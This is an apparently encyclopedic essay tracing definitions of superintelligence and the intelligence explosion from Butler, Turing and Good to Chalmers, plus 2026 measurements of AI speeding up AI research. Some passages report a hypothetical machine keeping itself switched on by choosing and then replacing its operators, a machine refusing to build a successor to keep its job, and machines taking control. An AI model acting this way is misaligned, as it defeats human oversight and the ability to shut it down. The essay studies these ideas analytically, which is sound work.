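# Superintelligence and the ultraintelligent machine: how the concepts were defined from Good to Bostrom, and how a computational agent differs from one in a human body

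## The terms, and the idea before 1959

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Most current discussion starts from this definition, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in a 2014 book. The British statistician I. J. Good had already defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, and the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later widened the notion to superhuman minds of any kind. Since a superintelligence remains hypothetical, the definition strongly affects what would count as one, whether it would need goals of its own, and whether it matters that it runs on computers and not in a human head.

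### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that tend to bring about some outcome, called its goal. A thermostat is about the simplest example. Its goal is a room temperature of 20 degrees, and it keeps the room near that by reading the temperature and switching the heating on or off. An agent's environment is everything outside it that it can observe or affect. For a thermostat, that is a boiler and the air in one room.

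*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) defines autonomous agents in a way meant to separate them from ordinary programs. An autonomous agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and by acting affects what it will sense later. Franklin and Graesser accepted that even a thermostat meets this definition. A payroll program does not, because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and after each run it sits idle until something starts it again. A spell-checker that runs on command fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects text as a person types might qualify. Agency also depends on the surroundings, so a robot whose only senses are visual is not an agent in the dark.

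Without these restrictions, every program would be an agent, because its "environment" could be whatever supplies its input and receives its output. Franklin and Graesser chose a broad definition that included thermostats and bacteria, and conceded that the class was probably too large to be useful without further conditions. Recent policy documents add such conditions. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reserves "AI agent" for an AI that can plan and work through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, with little or no human oversight, which excludes thermostats. The broad sense is still the better one to begin with, since much of the argument over superintelligence concerns how little a system needs before it makes sense to talk about its goals.

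A thermostat does not want anything, so the word "goal" needs a definition that works for machines. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which ascribes a goal to a system only if doing so helps to predict what the system will do. For example, someone who thinks that the neighbour's cat wants to get into the kitchen can predict that it will try the window once the door is shut. A system can meet this test easily, and meeting it does not imply feeling or awareness.

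Autonomy is the ability to choose and carry out steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A robot vacuum cleaner has some autonomy because it finds its own way round the furniture, unlike one that a person has to push. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) acknowledges that there is no agreed definition and adopts the view that autonomy varies by degree and along several dimensions, including how far a system directs itself and how far it can manage without help.

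Autonomy also differs from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as independence from the user and capability as performance on tests. The robot vacuum cleaner is fairly autonomous but can do only one thing, whereas a pocket calculator beats any person at long division but does nothing until someone presses a key. In practice people blur the two. Most evaluations of autonomy, *Defining AI Agents* notes, rely on capability benchmarks, and one well-known scale ranks a system higher when it can automate a range of tasks instead of just one.

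### Narrow ability, general ability and AGI

The calculator's ability is narrow. An office worker who drafts a letter, learns an unfamiliar booking system and spots an error in a contract shows general ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches people across most cognitive tasks, such as software that could replace that worker in any desk job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the broader term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, whether or not they match people at them.

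The threshold for AGI is disputed. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets it at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and proposes giving machines the cognitive tests that psychologists give to people and scoring them from 0% to 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that the systems of 2024 and 2025 scored unevenly. They were strong on tasks that draw on knowledge but critically weak elsewhere, notably in storing long-term memories. They did not meet the standard because it requires matching a well-educated adult across all the abilities tested.

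*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. It also objects that a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI laboratory DeepMind, covers pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do but leaves out physical tasks such as walking. The first objection has some force against the word "general", but less against using people as a standard of comparison, which is all that the concept of superintelligence requires.

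The psychometric definition of AGI also leaves out autonomous agency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* attributes this omission to the structure of the tests. In principle, a program could have general ability under this definition without agency, because it could get a full score by answering the questions it was given and never starting a task on its own.

### What "emergence" means

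In its plain sense, "emerge" means to come into existence, as a new trade or disease does. If a company designed a superintelligent machine and switched it on, a superintelligence would have emerged in this sense, even though the company had planned the whole event. Writers on AI often use the word in a stronger sense.

*Emergence by training* occurs when an ability or a goal arises from learning or selection though nobody specified it. For example, a family that slips food to the dog at dinner may teach it to beg without meaning to. In AI, the usual process is gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers step by step to improve its performance on a training objective. The objective defines success without specifying how the model should achieve it. In one experiment that *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites, programs that played a simple game of hide-and-seek learned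 to use tools and coordinate with one another. The survey also describes a slower kind of selection outside the training run, in which developers, customers and regulators keep some models and discard others, much as an environment does with organisms. It adds that some researchers call an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. This usage applies whether or not anyone intended the ability.

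*Emergence by combination* occurs when many interacting parts come to behave as one agent, though none of them is that agent. The standard example is a termite colony. A single termite may be unable to build a mound, and it would be odd to say it has the goal of building one, yet that goal predicts the colony's behaviour very well. A hundred people carrying bricks move more than one person does, but this is mere accumulation because they are all doing the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a hypothetical group of moderation bots on a social network, each instructed only to raise engagement or to filter out unwanted posts, that together push users' politics in one direction. As of early 2025, the paper reported swarms of simple robots that build structures without central control, but no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents.

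*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) argues that interactions alone can give a system a high degree of agency even when its parts are much simpler, but that people must design or facilitate the properties this depends on. Sumpy, a small program which Franklin and Graesser describe, is an example. It looked after a file system and consisted of four lesser agents: one wandered about, one compressed files, one backed them up, and one put Sumpy to sleep when the computer was busy. Its makers planned all of this, so a system's ability to do more than its parts is not, by itself, evidence that nobody designed it.

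### In a computer, and in a body

An agent exists in a computational environment when what it senses and changes consists of programs, data and networks. Sumpy, for example, sensed by running the command that lists files and moved by running the command that changes directory. An email filter is a more familiar example. Both still depend on the physical world, since they need a processor and electricity, and their effects can extend well beyond the machine if a person reads a message and acts on it.

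Not everyone has counted software as an agent. Franklin and Graesser quote a 1991 definition that required purposeful action "in the real world". They themselves divide agents into three kingdoms, biological, robotic and computational, and include computer viruses as a class of computational agent. Official usage also includes software. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is and does?* describes systems that perceive and act in both physical and virtual environments.

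A mind in a human body runs on a living brain. It takes in information through the eyes, ears and skin, and uses muscles for every action, including speech and typing. An accountant may spend all day on the same spreadsheets as a program, but she reads them with her eyes, enters figures with her fingers, and needs to eat. A robot is a separate case, in which a computer controls an artificial body. The mathematician Alan Turing considered thinking machines without bodies in a 1948 report and returned to the contrast in a 1951 talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He imagined a machine with no hands or feet, no need to eat and no desire to smoke. It would therefore spend most of its time on chess, Go and perhaps bridge, and communicate with its teacher through a typewriter keyboard.

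### The word "superintelligence"

The word "superintelligence" was in use long before anyone applied it to machines. Nerlich (2024) traces its history in *Superintelligence*, a short piece based on the Oxford English Dictionary and a newspaper database. The earliest recorded use Nerlich found is from 1822, in the phrase "divine superintelligence", where it meant a being, whether God, a god or some other spirit. From 1839 it could also mean a capacity, a spiritual or paranormal insight beyond the normal human range. By about 1876 it meant very great intelligence, the kind one might attribute to a gifted person. The dictionary's latest example, from 2007, is about science and computer whizzes in films.

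None of those senses is about machines. English-language newspapers seem to have first applied the word to a machine in 1977, in a review of Algis Budrys's novel *Michaelmas*, in which a newsman steers world events with the help of Domino, a self-aware artificial intelligence. In 1981 a newspaper announced a coming debate on "creating superintelligence", treated as a real decision that people might face decades or centuries later. A book or journal outside the database may have used the word this way earlier. The word stayed rare until about 2014, when Bostrom's book appeared. News coverage then rose sharply around 2022, which Nerlich thinks probably reflects the release of ChatGPT.

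Merriam-Webster's entry for *superintelligence* now gives two senses, an entity that surpasses humans and an extremely high degree of intelligence. The first sense is older, so today's writers who use the word as a countable noun have returned to the usage of 1822. The dictionary's definition covers an entity that surpasses humans in overall intelligence "or in some particular measure of intelligence". This is loose enough that, read literally, it might include a strong chess program, which Good's and Bostrom's definitions both exclude.

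### Machines beyond us, 1863 to 1958

The idea that machines might overtake people came before the terms for it. Defining it requires specifying which people the machine must beat, at which activities, and by how much. Good specified all three in 1965, while each of his best-known predecessors had left out something different.

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, came to the subject through biology. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he obtained *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue on Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. The paper printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. Butler reasoned that plants had developed from minerals, animals had followed plants, and a mechanical kingdom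 had now sprung up. He argued that human use did for machines what natural selection did for living things, so that the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century had given rise to the watch. In his account, humanity's successor arises because people repeatedly choose the more useful machine, without anyone designing a successor.

Butler expected people to end up as "the inferior race", standing to machines as horses and dogs stand to people, and probably well treated. The one obstacle he saw was that machines would depend on people to reproduce until they developed reproductive organs of their own, although machinery was already helping to make machinery. He closes the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed at once, and adds that if this is impossible, human servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he also looks forward to a "fertile union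 between two steam engines". But Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that he reworked the idea as "The Book of the Machines" in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*.

Butler never says that the machines will be more intelligent than people. He says that people will be inferior "in power" and in self-control. The machines will have a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race", so it is a counterpart to intellect rather than a greater amount of it. In the terms above, he is describing autonomy and supremacy. His machines help to manufacture other machines but do not design better ones.

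Turing's subject is plainly intelligence. In a 1951 talk broadcast on BBC radio, he argues that a machine could simulate the human mind very closely if it learned from experience. The machine he sketches would keep a memory of every statement and every move, with indexes for looking up what it did in similar situations and how things turned out. A schoolmaster would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. A tape of random digits would keep its choices from depending wholly on its schooling.

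Turing discusses machines that surpass people only in the last paragraph. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that such machines are possible. Once the method had started, he says, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concludes that "at some stage therefore" people would have to expect the machines "to take control", and he refers to *Erewhon* for a picture of this. Longevity and conversation might explain how the machines get ahead of people, but they do not explain why the machines would take control, and the only source of motivation he describes is the two keys the schoolmaster operates. He also does not say that the machines would design their successors, the step on which Good's argument rests.

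He gives no definition either, and says that his claim about machines that think like people "cannot, I think, be given an exact statement". He has the same difficulty when he discusses the random tape. If an experimenter dictates ten of the machine's yes-or-no choices, chance alone would produce the same ten in one machine out of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so about one undoctored machine in 1,024 should develop as highly as the doctored one. He says this is also hard to state accurately, because "degree of development" is a subjective idea. Saying that a machine has outstripped us requires some scale of development.

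The third predecessor is the mathematician John von Neumann, and the evidence is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years. Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in human life that came with it, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam quotes von Neumann directly in the preceding sentence but paraphrases the conversation in this one. He does not date the conversation or say which of them chose the phrase.

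The phrase comes from mathematics. In any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, so its behaviour further away is no guide to its behaviour there. The phrase therefore suits a future that cannot be predicted by extrapolation, and Vinge later made "singularity" the common name for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Ulam's sentence, however, does not mention thinking machines. Von Neumann worked on the theory of automata in his last years, and Ulam discusses that work elsewhere in the obituary, but does not connect it with the singularity.

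## Good's ultraintelligent machine, 1959 to 1965

Von Neumann's theory of automata contained part of the argument that I. J. Good later made about thinking machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, quotes from lectures that von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He argued that there is a critical size below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves, and above which each machine can build a more complex one, in a process that can become "explosive". He was describing complexity in general and did not claim in this passage that the machines would think.

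Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) used almost the same expressions for artificial brains. Good, who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, gave the paper as a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958. He cites von Neumann, but for work on making reliable machines from unreliable parts, so it is unclear whether he borrowed the wording.

### "Explosion" and "critical size"

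Most of the lecture is about the perceptron, a network of artificial neurons with which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped to make a machine learn to tell shapes apart. Good also defines learning for anything that has an aim and a procedure for pursuing it. Such a thing learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in ways that tend to improve the procedure. If it also improves its method of making those changes, he calls this type II learning, and the series can continue. For example, a student who corrects her mistakes in French is learning in the ordinary way. If she finds that flash cards work better than lists and switches to them, she has improved how she learns, which is type II learning.

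On the last page, Good says that once engineers have a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. At that point, he says, an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and people will no longer have to work. This might lead to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem. Good concludes that the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings, but he does not explain how.

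He also thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be very useful until it neared a critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore considered AI programs for ordinary computers especially important, because work on them would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. The critical size was a guess, and later history counts against it. Companies sold AI programs for translation and speech recognition for years while no machine could design its own successor unaided.

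Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, divides the route to the intelligence explosion into stages. Because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and only about a million of those years were spent in human form, he concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than an ordinary baby. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The argument is weak where it uses evolutionary time to estimate engineering cost, because the two do not rise together. Calculators outdo people at arithmetic, which is recent in evolutionary terms, while robots have had difficulty walking over rough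 ground, which is an ancient ability.

In a note to the essay, Good defined "explosive" as progress far faster than any in the history of science. This definition does not require endless growth. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case, machines would be "fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and would translate languages and write mostly uninspired music and poetry, but any explosion in science would have to come from specially bred human geniuses. He thought a ceiling was unlikely.

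In the essay, Good also answered the objection that a machine without pleasure or pain cannot have motives. He replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had them, and that machines might be able to feel after all. The missile example anticipates Dennett's test for ascribing goals. Good expected several ultraintelligent machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" whether they were one machine or many. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought, the machines would presumably hold a summit by satellite and decide to join together. He wanted the United Nations to control the result.

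### The definition of 1965

The definition now in common use comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good first drafted in April 1963. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as a "machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...".

The word "machine" excludes the bred geniuses of the 1962 essay. It also seems to exclude a person working closely with a computer, which Good expected to produce the best intellectual work until an ultraintelligent machine arrived. The word "can" means the definition requires only ability, so a machine able to do better physics than any physicist would still qualify if nobody ever asked it to do physics. The definition does not mention goals, feelings or starting work unasked, so in principle a machine that only answered questions could meet it.

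A machine slightly better than the best living mathematician would not "far surpass" him, but Good does not say how much better it must be or give a scale for measuring this. Turing had met the same difficulty with his "degree of development".

The hardest part of Good's definition to meet is "all the intellectual activities". An unbeatable chess program does not meet it, and neither would a machine that outdid everyone in science and law but was worse at comedy than the best comedian. Good does not list the activities or explain which ones count as intellectual. Playing the violin, for example, takes both judgement and trained fingers, and he gives no rule for separating them. He names only the design of machines, because his argument depends on it.

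"Any man however clever" compares the machine with the best individual in each activity, but not with groups. This matters because large groups design computers. A machine could surpass every engineer individually and still know less, and get less done, than the industry that built it. If it far surpassed each engineer and its owners could run many copies, it might soon catch up with the industry, but the definition does not guarantee that the machine can improve on what its makers achieved together.

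### The machine he had in mind

The definition doesn't specify how the machine works, but Good expected a very large artificial neural network that was "ultraparallel", meaning that a great many of its parts would work at the same time. He estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, and thought that computer components might come to work a million times faster than neurons. Even then, one component could replace at most a million neurons, so matching the cortex would take at least 5,000 components working at once. He was not certain of this, since some of the brain's activity may only make up for unreliable neurons, in which case a machine with reliable parts could manage with less.

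To connect so many artificial neurons, Good suggested giving each a tiny short-range radio transmitter and receiver. Two neurons would be connected if they were on the same or nearby frequencies, and the strength of the connection would depend on how accurately they were tuned. Rewarding the machine would improve the tuning of the connections it had just used. In a more general version of the learning rule, each connection has a fixed set of possible strengths. A connection that helps to produce a successful result has a small chance of moving up one step, and one that lies idle for long enough has a small chance of moving down. Both chances must be small, or the strengths would change too fast for the machine to be useful.

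The network would have a "sensorium and motorium", organs for input and output, and its instructor would teach it like a child, with positive and negative reinforcement. It would need to handle ordinary language well so that the instructor could teach it quickly and later learn from it. Good added that education would be easier if the machine were "somewhat of a robot", because what a robot does is concrete. Good's machine might have hands and feet, which Turing had been willing to imagine a machine without, but only as an aid to learning, since the definition covers only intellectual activities.

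Much of the paper is about meaning. Good thought that the brain remembers what a sentence meant and drops the wording because this saves space. If each idea can be expressed in 100 ways, a memory that linked sentences to sentences would need 100 × 100, or 10,000, links for every link between ideas. A machine would benefit from the same saving, so it would have to work with meanings. Its designers would not have to solve every problem about meaning beforehand, because the ability to handle meaning might emerge as the network was trained by reinforcement.

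All of this concerned only the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design later ones, and Good declined to guess what principles they would use. His preference for large neural networks has held up, since today's leading AI models are such networks, although their connections are numbers in a program rather than radio links.

### Its worth, its control and its date

Since the machine would be very expensive, Good tried to estimate what it would be worth. He started from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world. He suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £10¹⁷, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million. That is a billionth of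 a megakeynes, so on these figures even a one-in-a-billion chance of success would repay the outlay. The argument depends almost entirely on the huge value assigned to the machine, and Good conceded that its "sign is uncertain". If the machine did harm on the same scale, the same calculation would be an equally strong argument against building it.

B. V. Bowden remarked on British television in 1962 that building a machine with a man's intelligence was pointless, because it is easier to construct human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build it could reach ultraintelligence for double the cost. This was a larger premium than the small percentage he had allowed for a baby Newton, and he gave no data for either estimate.

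Good opens the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In its best-known sentence, he calls the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on the dangers of AI, Barrat observes that most people who quote the passage leave out the opening claim and the proviso. Good himself left out the proviso when he repeated the point in his conclusions.

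Under the proviso, people would learn how to control the machine by asking it, so they would have to trust its answer before they could control it. In the lecture, the builders were to give the machine the right aim from the start, whereas in 1965 safety depends on the machine's temperament. Vinge later objected that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers. In a passage quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, he argued that human control of the power switch would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, well paid and old enough not to worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. This assumes that the machine would try to stay switched on, which the definition does not require. Good concluded that people should keep an eye on the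 machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians.

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In the lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, with a range of about 13 to 30, if it came within a century at all. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century.

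He also seems to have changed his mind about whether people would survive. The evidence is a single document, a short autobiography that Good wrote in 1998 for an award ceremony, where nobody read it out. Barrat got it from Good's longtime assistant. In it Good quotes his opening sentence about the survival of man and says he now suspects that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and compared people to lemmings. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome 40 years earlier, so what changed was his view of how likely it was. Competition between countries had worried him less in 1962, when he thought the rival machines would merge.

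### The explosion as an argument

Good gives the argument for an intelligence explosion in one sentence and says that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Written out, it has three premises:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine can design a machine better than itself.
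3. The better machine can design a still better one, and so on, and each machine uses its ability.

Even if all three premises are true, they do not imply the conclusion that machine intelligence will rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind. They imply that each machine is better than the one before, but not by how much. A sequence can rise for ever without passing a low limit, as 1.9, 1.99, 1.999 and so on never passes 2.

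In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) set out to repair the argument. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades after that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. Each step holds "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to proceed, stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems.

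He gives two reasons to expect human-level AI. First, the brain seems to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce what it does. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. An opponent can reply that evolution needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complex to repeat.

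He relies on what he calls an extendible method for the step to AI+, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies is not obviously extendible, since people don't have cleverer children by getting better at conceiving them. Simulating a brain may not be either, because a more exact copy of an ordinary brain would be no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is, because its users can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

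In the step from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers restates Good's explosion and adds the quantity it lacked, the size of each improvement. He takes the gap in intelligence between the first AI+ and its maker and requires every later machine to exceed its own maker by at least as much. This depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The table shows how much the result depends on this thesis by giving a machine's ability, relative to a starting level of 1, under three assumptions about how much each generation gains on the last.

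| Gain in each generation | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 times | 117 times | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the generation's number) | 1.33 times | 1.56 times | No limit, but 100 times takes more than 10¹⁹ generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving) | 1.21 times | 1.21 times | Never passes about 1.21 times |

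A steady 10 per cent gain compounds to 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. If each gain is half the previous one, every machine is still better than its maker, as Good's premises require, but the gains add up to no more than 20 per cent however long the series runs, and compounding adds little to that. In the middle row, improvement has no ceiling, but nobody would call it an explosion.

These figures also depend on the scale. Chalmers points out that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one, where the 117-fold rise becomes 50 equal steps. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence. Good left "far surpass" undefined, and without an agreed scale there is no fact about whether gains are steady or shrinking.

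The table does not show time either. At two years each, 50 generations take a century. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", for which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published an argument in 1985. Suppose human-level machines design computer chips and double the chips' speed after two years. Running on the faster chips, the machines do the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the two years' worth after that in six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 4, all the generations fit into four years. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but Chalmers sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near those limits.

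### Objections and replies

One objection is that intelligence is not a single quantity, so a 10 per cent gain in it means nothing. Chalmers replies that the argument does not need the word "intelligence", only some capacity that improves the ability to create systems with more of that capacity. His example is programming skill, since a better programmer may be able to write a program that programs better still. An explosion in programming would matter beyond programming if it also improved other abilities, such as doing science. This version requires much less than Good's definition, because a machine that failed at most intellectual activities could start an explosion if it was good enough at designing its successors.

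The other abilities might not follow, however. Software might become superb at writing software and remain poor at settling a border dispute. Chalmers treats this as an open question, and suggests that a system with great design skill could at least create other systems with the missing abilities. This works only if those abilities can be designed. If an ability depends on years of dealing with real people, or on slow experiments, a lack of design skill is not the main obstacle.

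Another worry is that intelligence may have an upper limit close to the human level. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop there. Good had suggested that the human head may be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, which would explain the human level without a general limit on intelligence. In the same note he considered that a brain with too many neurons might become unmanageable, as some companies and countries do, though he preferred other explanations. Progress might also reach a dead end in design, where every small change makes the system worse although much better designs exist. Chalmers answers that a mind can be changed in a great many directions, and that designers, unlike evolution, can see a promising design some distance away and jump to it.

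Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle to self-amplification. He replies that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence might well produce a gain of more than 10 per cent in the next generation. Even among people, he says, the relatively small difference between Turing and an average person is the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The example is weak support because Turing also had years of training and worked among other gifted people. It also shows only how much one gain in ability can achieve, while the thesis is that equal gains can follow one another many times, even after the easiest improvements have been made. Chalmers's more modest fallback is that a limited rise in intelligence with a large rise in speed would still have some of the same effects.

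The machines might also be able to improve themselves but not do it. Good discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He suggested letting the machine improve itself by acquiring new equipment, so that no successor would replace it. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, since people might decide against building AI+, or AI+ systems might decide against building anything better. A single machine that strongly valued creating better ones might be enough to overcome this, but only if it came first, because other machines might otherwise hold it back. Although the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not include goals, the explosion depends on someone wanting the next machine, and that could be the people who own the current one.

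### AI research with AI help in 2026

When Chalmers wrote, there was almost no evidence for or against the proportionality thesis. By 2026 AI systems were doing part of AI research, so researchers could measure how much a better model speeds up work on the next one. These measurements are relevant even if none of the systems meets Good's definition, because Chalmers noted that the process could in principle start below the human level if a system was good enough at improving itself.

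Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, dispute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In their models, an explosion may not happen if new ideas become harder to find or something other than intelligence runs short. They model progress in algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, it rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

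Efficiency affects future progress in two ways. Past improvements change how hard the next one is to find. They also make models more capable, and capable models help researchers to find improvements. The economists express each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress speeds up by itself, with no extra people or computing, if

*direct effect + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.*

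Suppose, with invented numbers, that these three elasticities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7, so efficiency keeps rising, but by a smaller percentage each year. If models became twice as useful for discovery, the last number would be 1.6 and the total 1.1, and efficiency would rise by a larger percentage each year.

A total of exactly 1 gives steady percentage growth, as would 10 per cent generations of equal length. The test for acceleration is therefore slightly stricter than the proportionality thesis. It is also stricter than what Good meant in 1962 by an explosion, since steady growth at a high enough rate would be far faster than the growth of any science so far. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so the help that models give to researchers has to make up the difference.

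Bottlenecks can limit that help. If writing code takes half the time of a research project and a model cuts that time to zero, the project goes only twice as fast. The other half may be spent choosing which ideas to test or waiting for experiments to run on scarce computers. Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, several uses of computing, and data as inputs that might slow progress in this way.

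AI companies have published their own figures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from writing all their code by hand, to copying short pieces from chatbots, to using agents that write and edit whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the report, Anthropic's model Claude now writes 80 per cent of the company's code, compared with less than 5 per cent before the company released a preview of its coding agent. Code output per person rose eightfold. These changes are large, but Anthropic measured them itself, and an eightfold rise in code doesn't imply an eightfold rise in discoveries. Some of the added code may also be code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

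On his weblog, Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart of what the median researcher there spends on AI each day. The amount was near zero in February 2026, about $150 in early July and roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that the last increase came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, this is the feedback that Good's argument depends on, with a better model doing more of the work at the laboratory that will build the next one. But the chart does not show what the researchers got for the money.

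METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested results using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, a compounded gain of a little over 4 per cent a step. As The Decoder reported, METR estimated that each 1 per cent had taken people about 16 hours, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models an already highly optimised version and a budget of up to $10,000 each, enough for about four percentage points at the human rate. The models made only small contributions. METR called its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and the contest is one narrow task, but the test resembles Good's premise more closely than a count of lines of code does.

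Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and report a common view that agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a large early speed-up is a poor guide to later ones, because it does not show that agents can make the harder improvements.

Cunningham and colleagues use the available evidence to estimate roughly whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. On this estimate,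 AI progress does speed up AI research, but not enough to sustain an acceleration. They add that the effect has been growing lately and could pass the threshold in the near future.

The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. In a July note about the paper, two of its authors at METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They found no overwhelming evidence for any single bottleneck and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also asked AI companies to publish more data. The share of technical advances that AI produces would be among the most useful figures, and it is closer to what Good had in mind than the share of code AI produces.

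## Vinge, Yudkowsky and the routes to superhuman intelligence, 1983 to 2001

Good's intelligence explosion starts with a machine that people deliberately build. Vernor Vinge allowed that it could also start with something other than a machine, or with something nobody meant to make.

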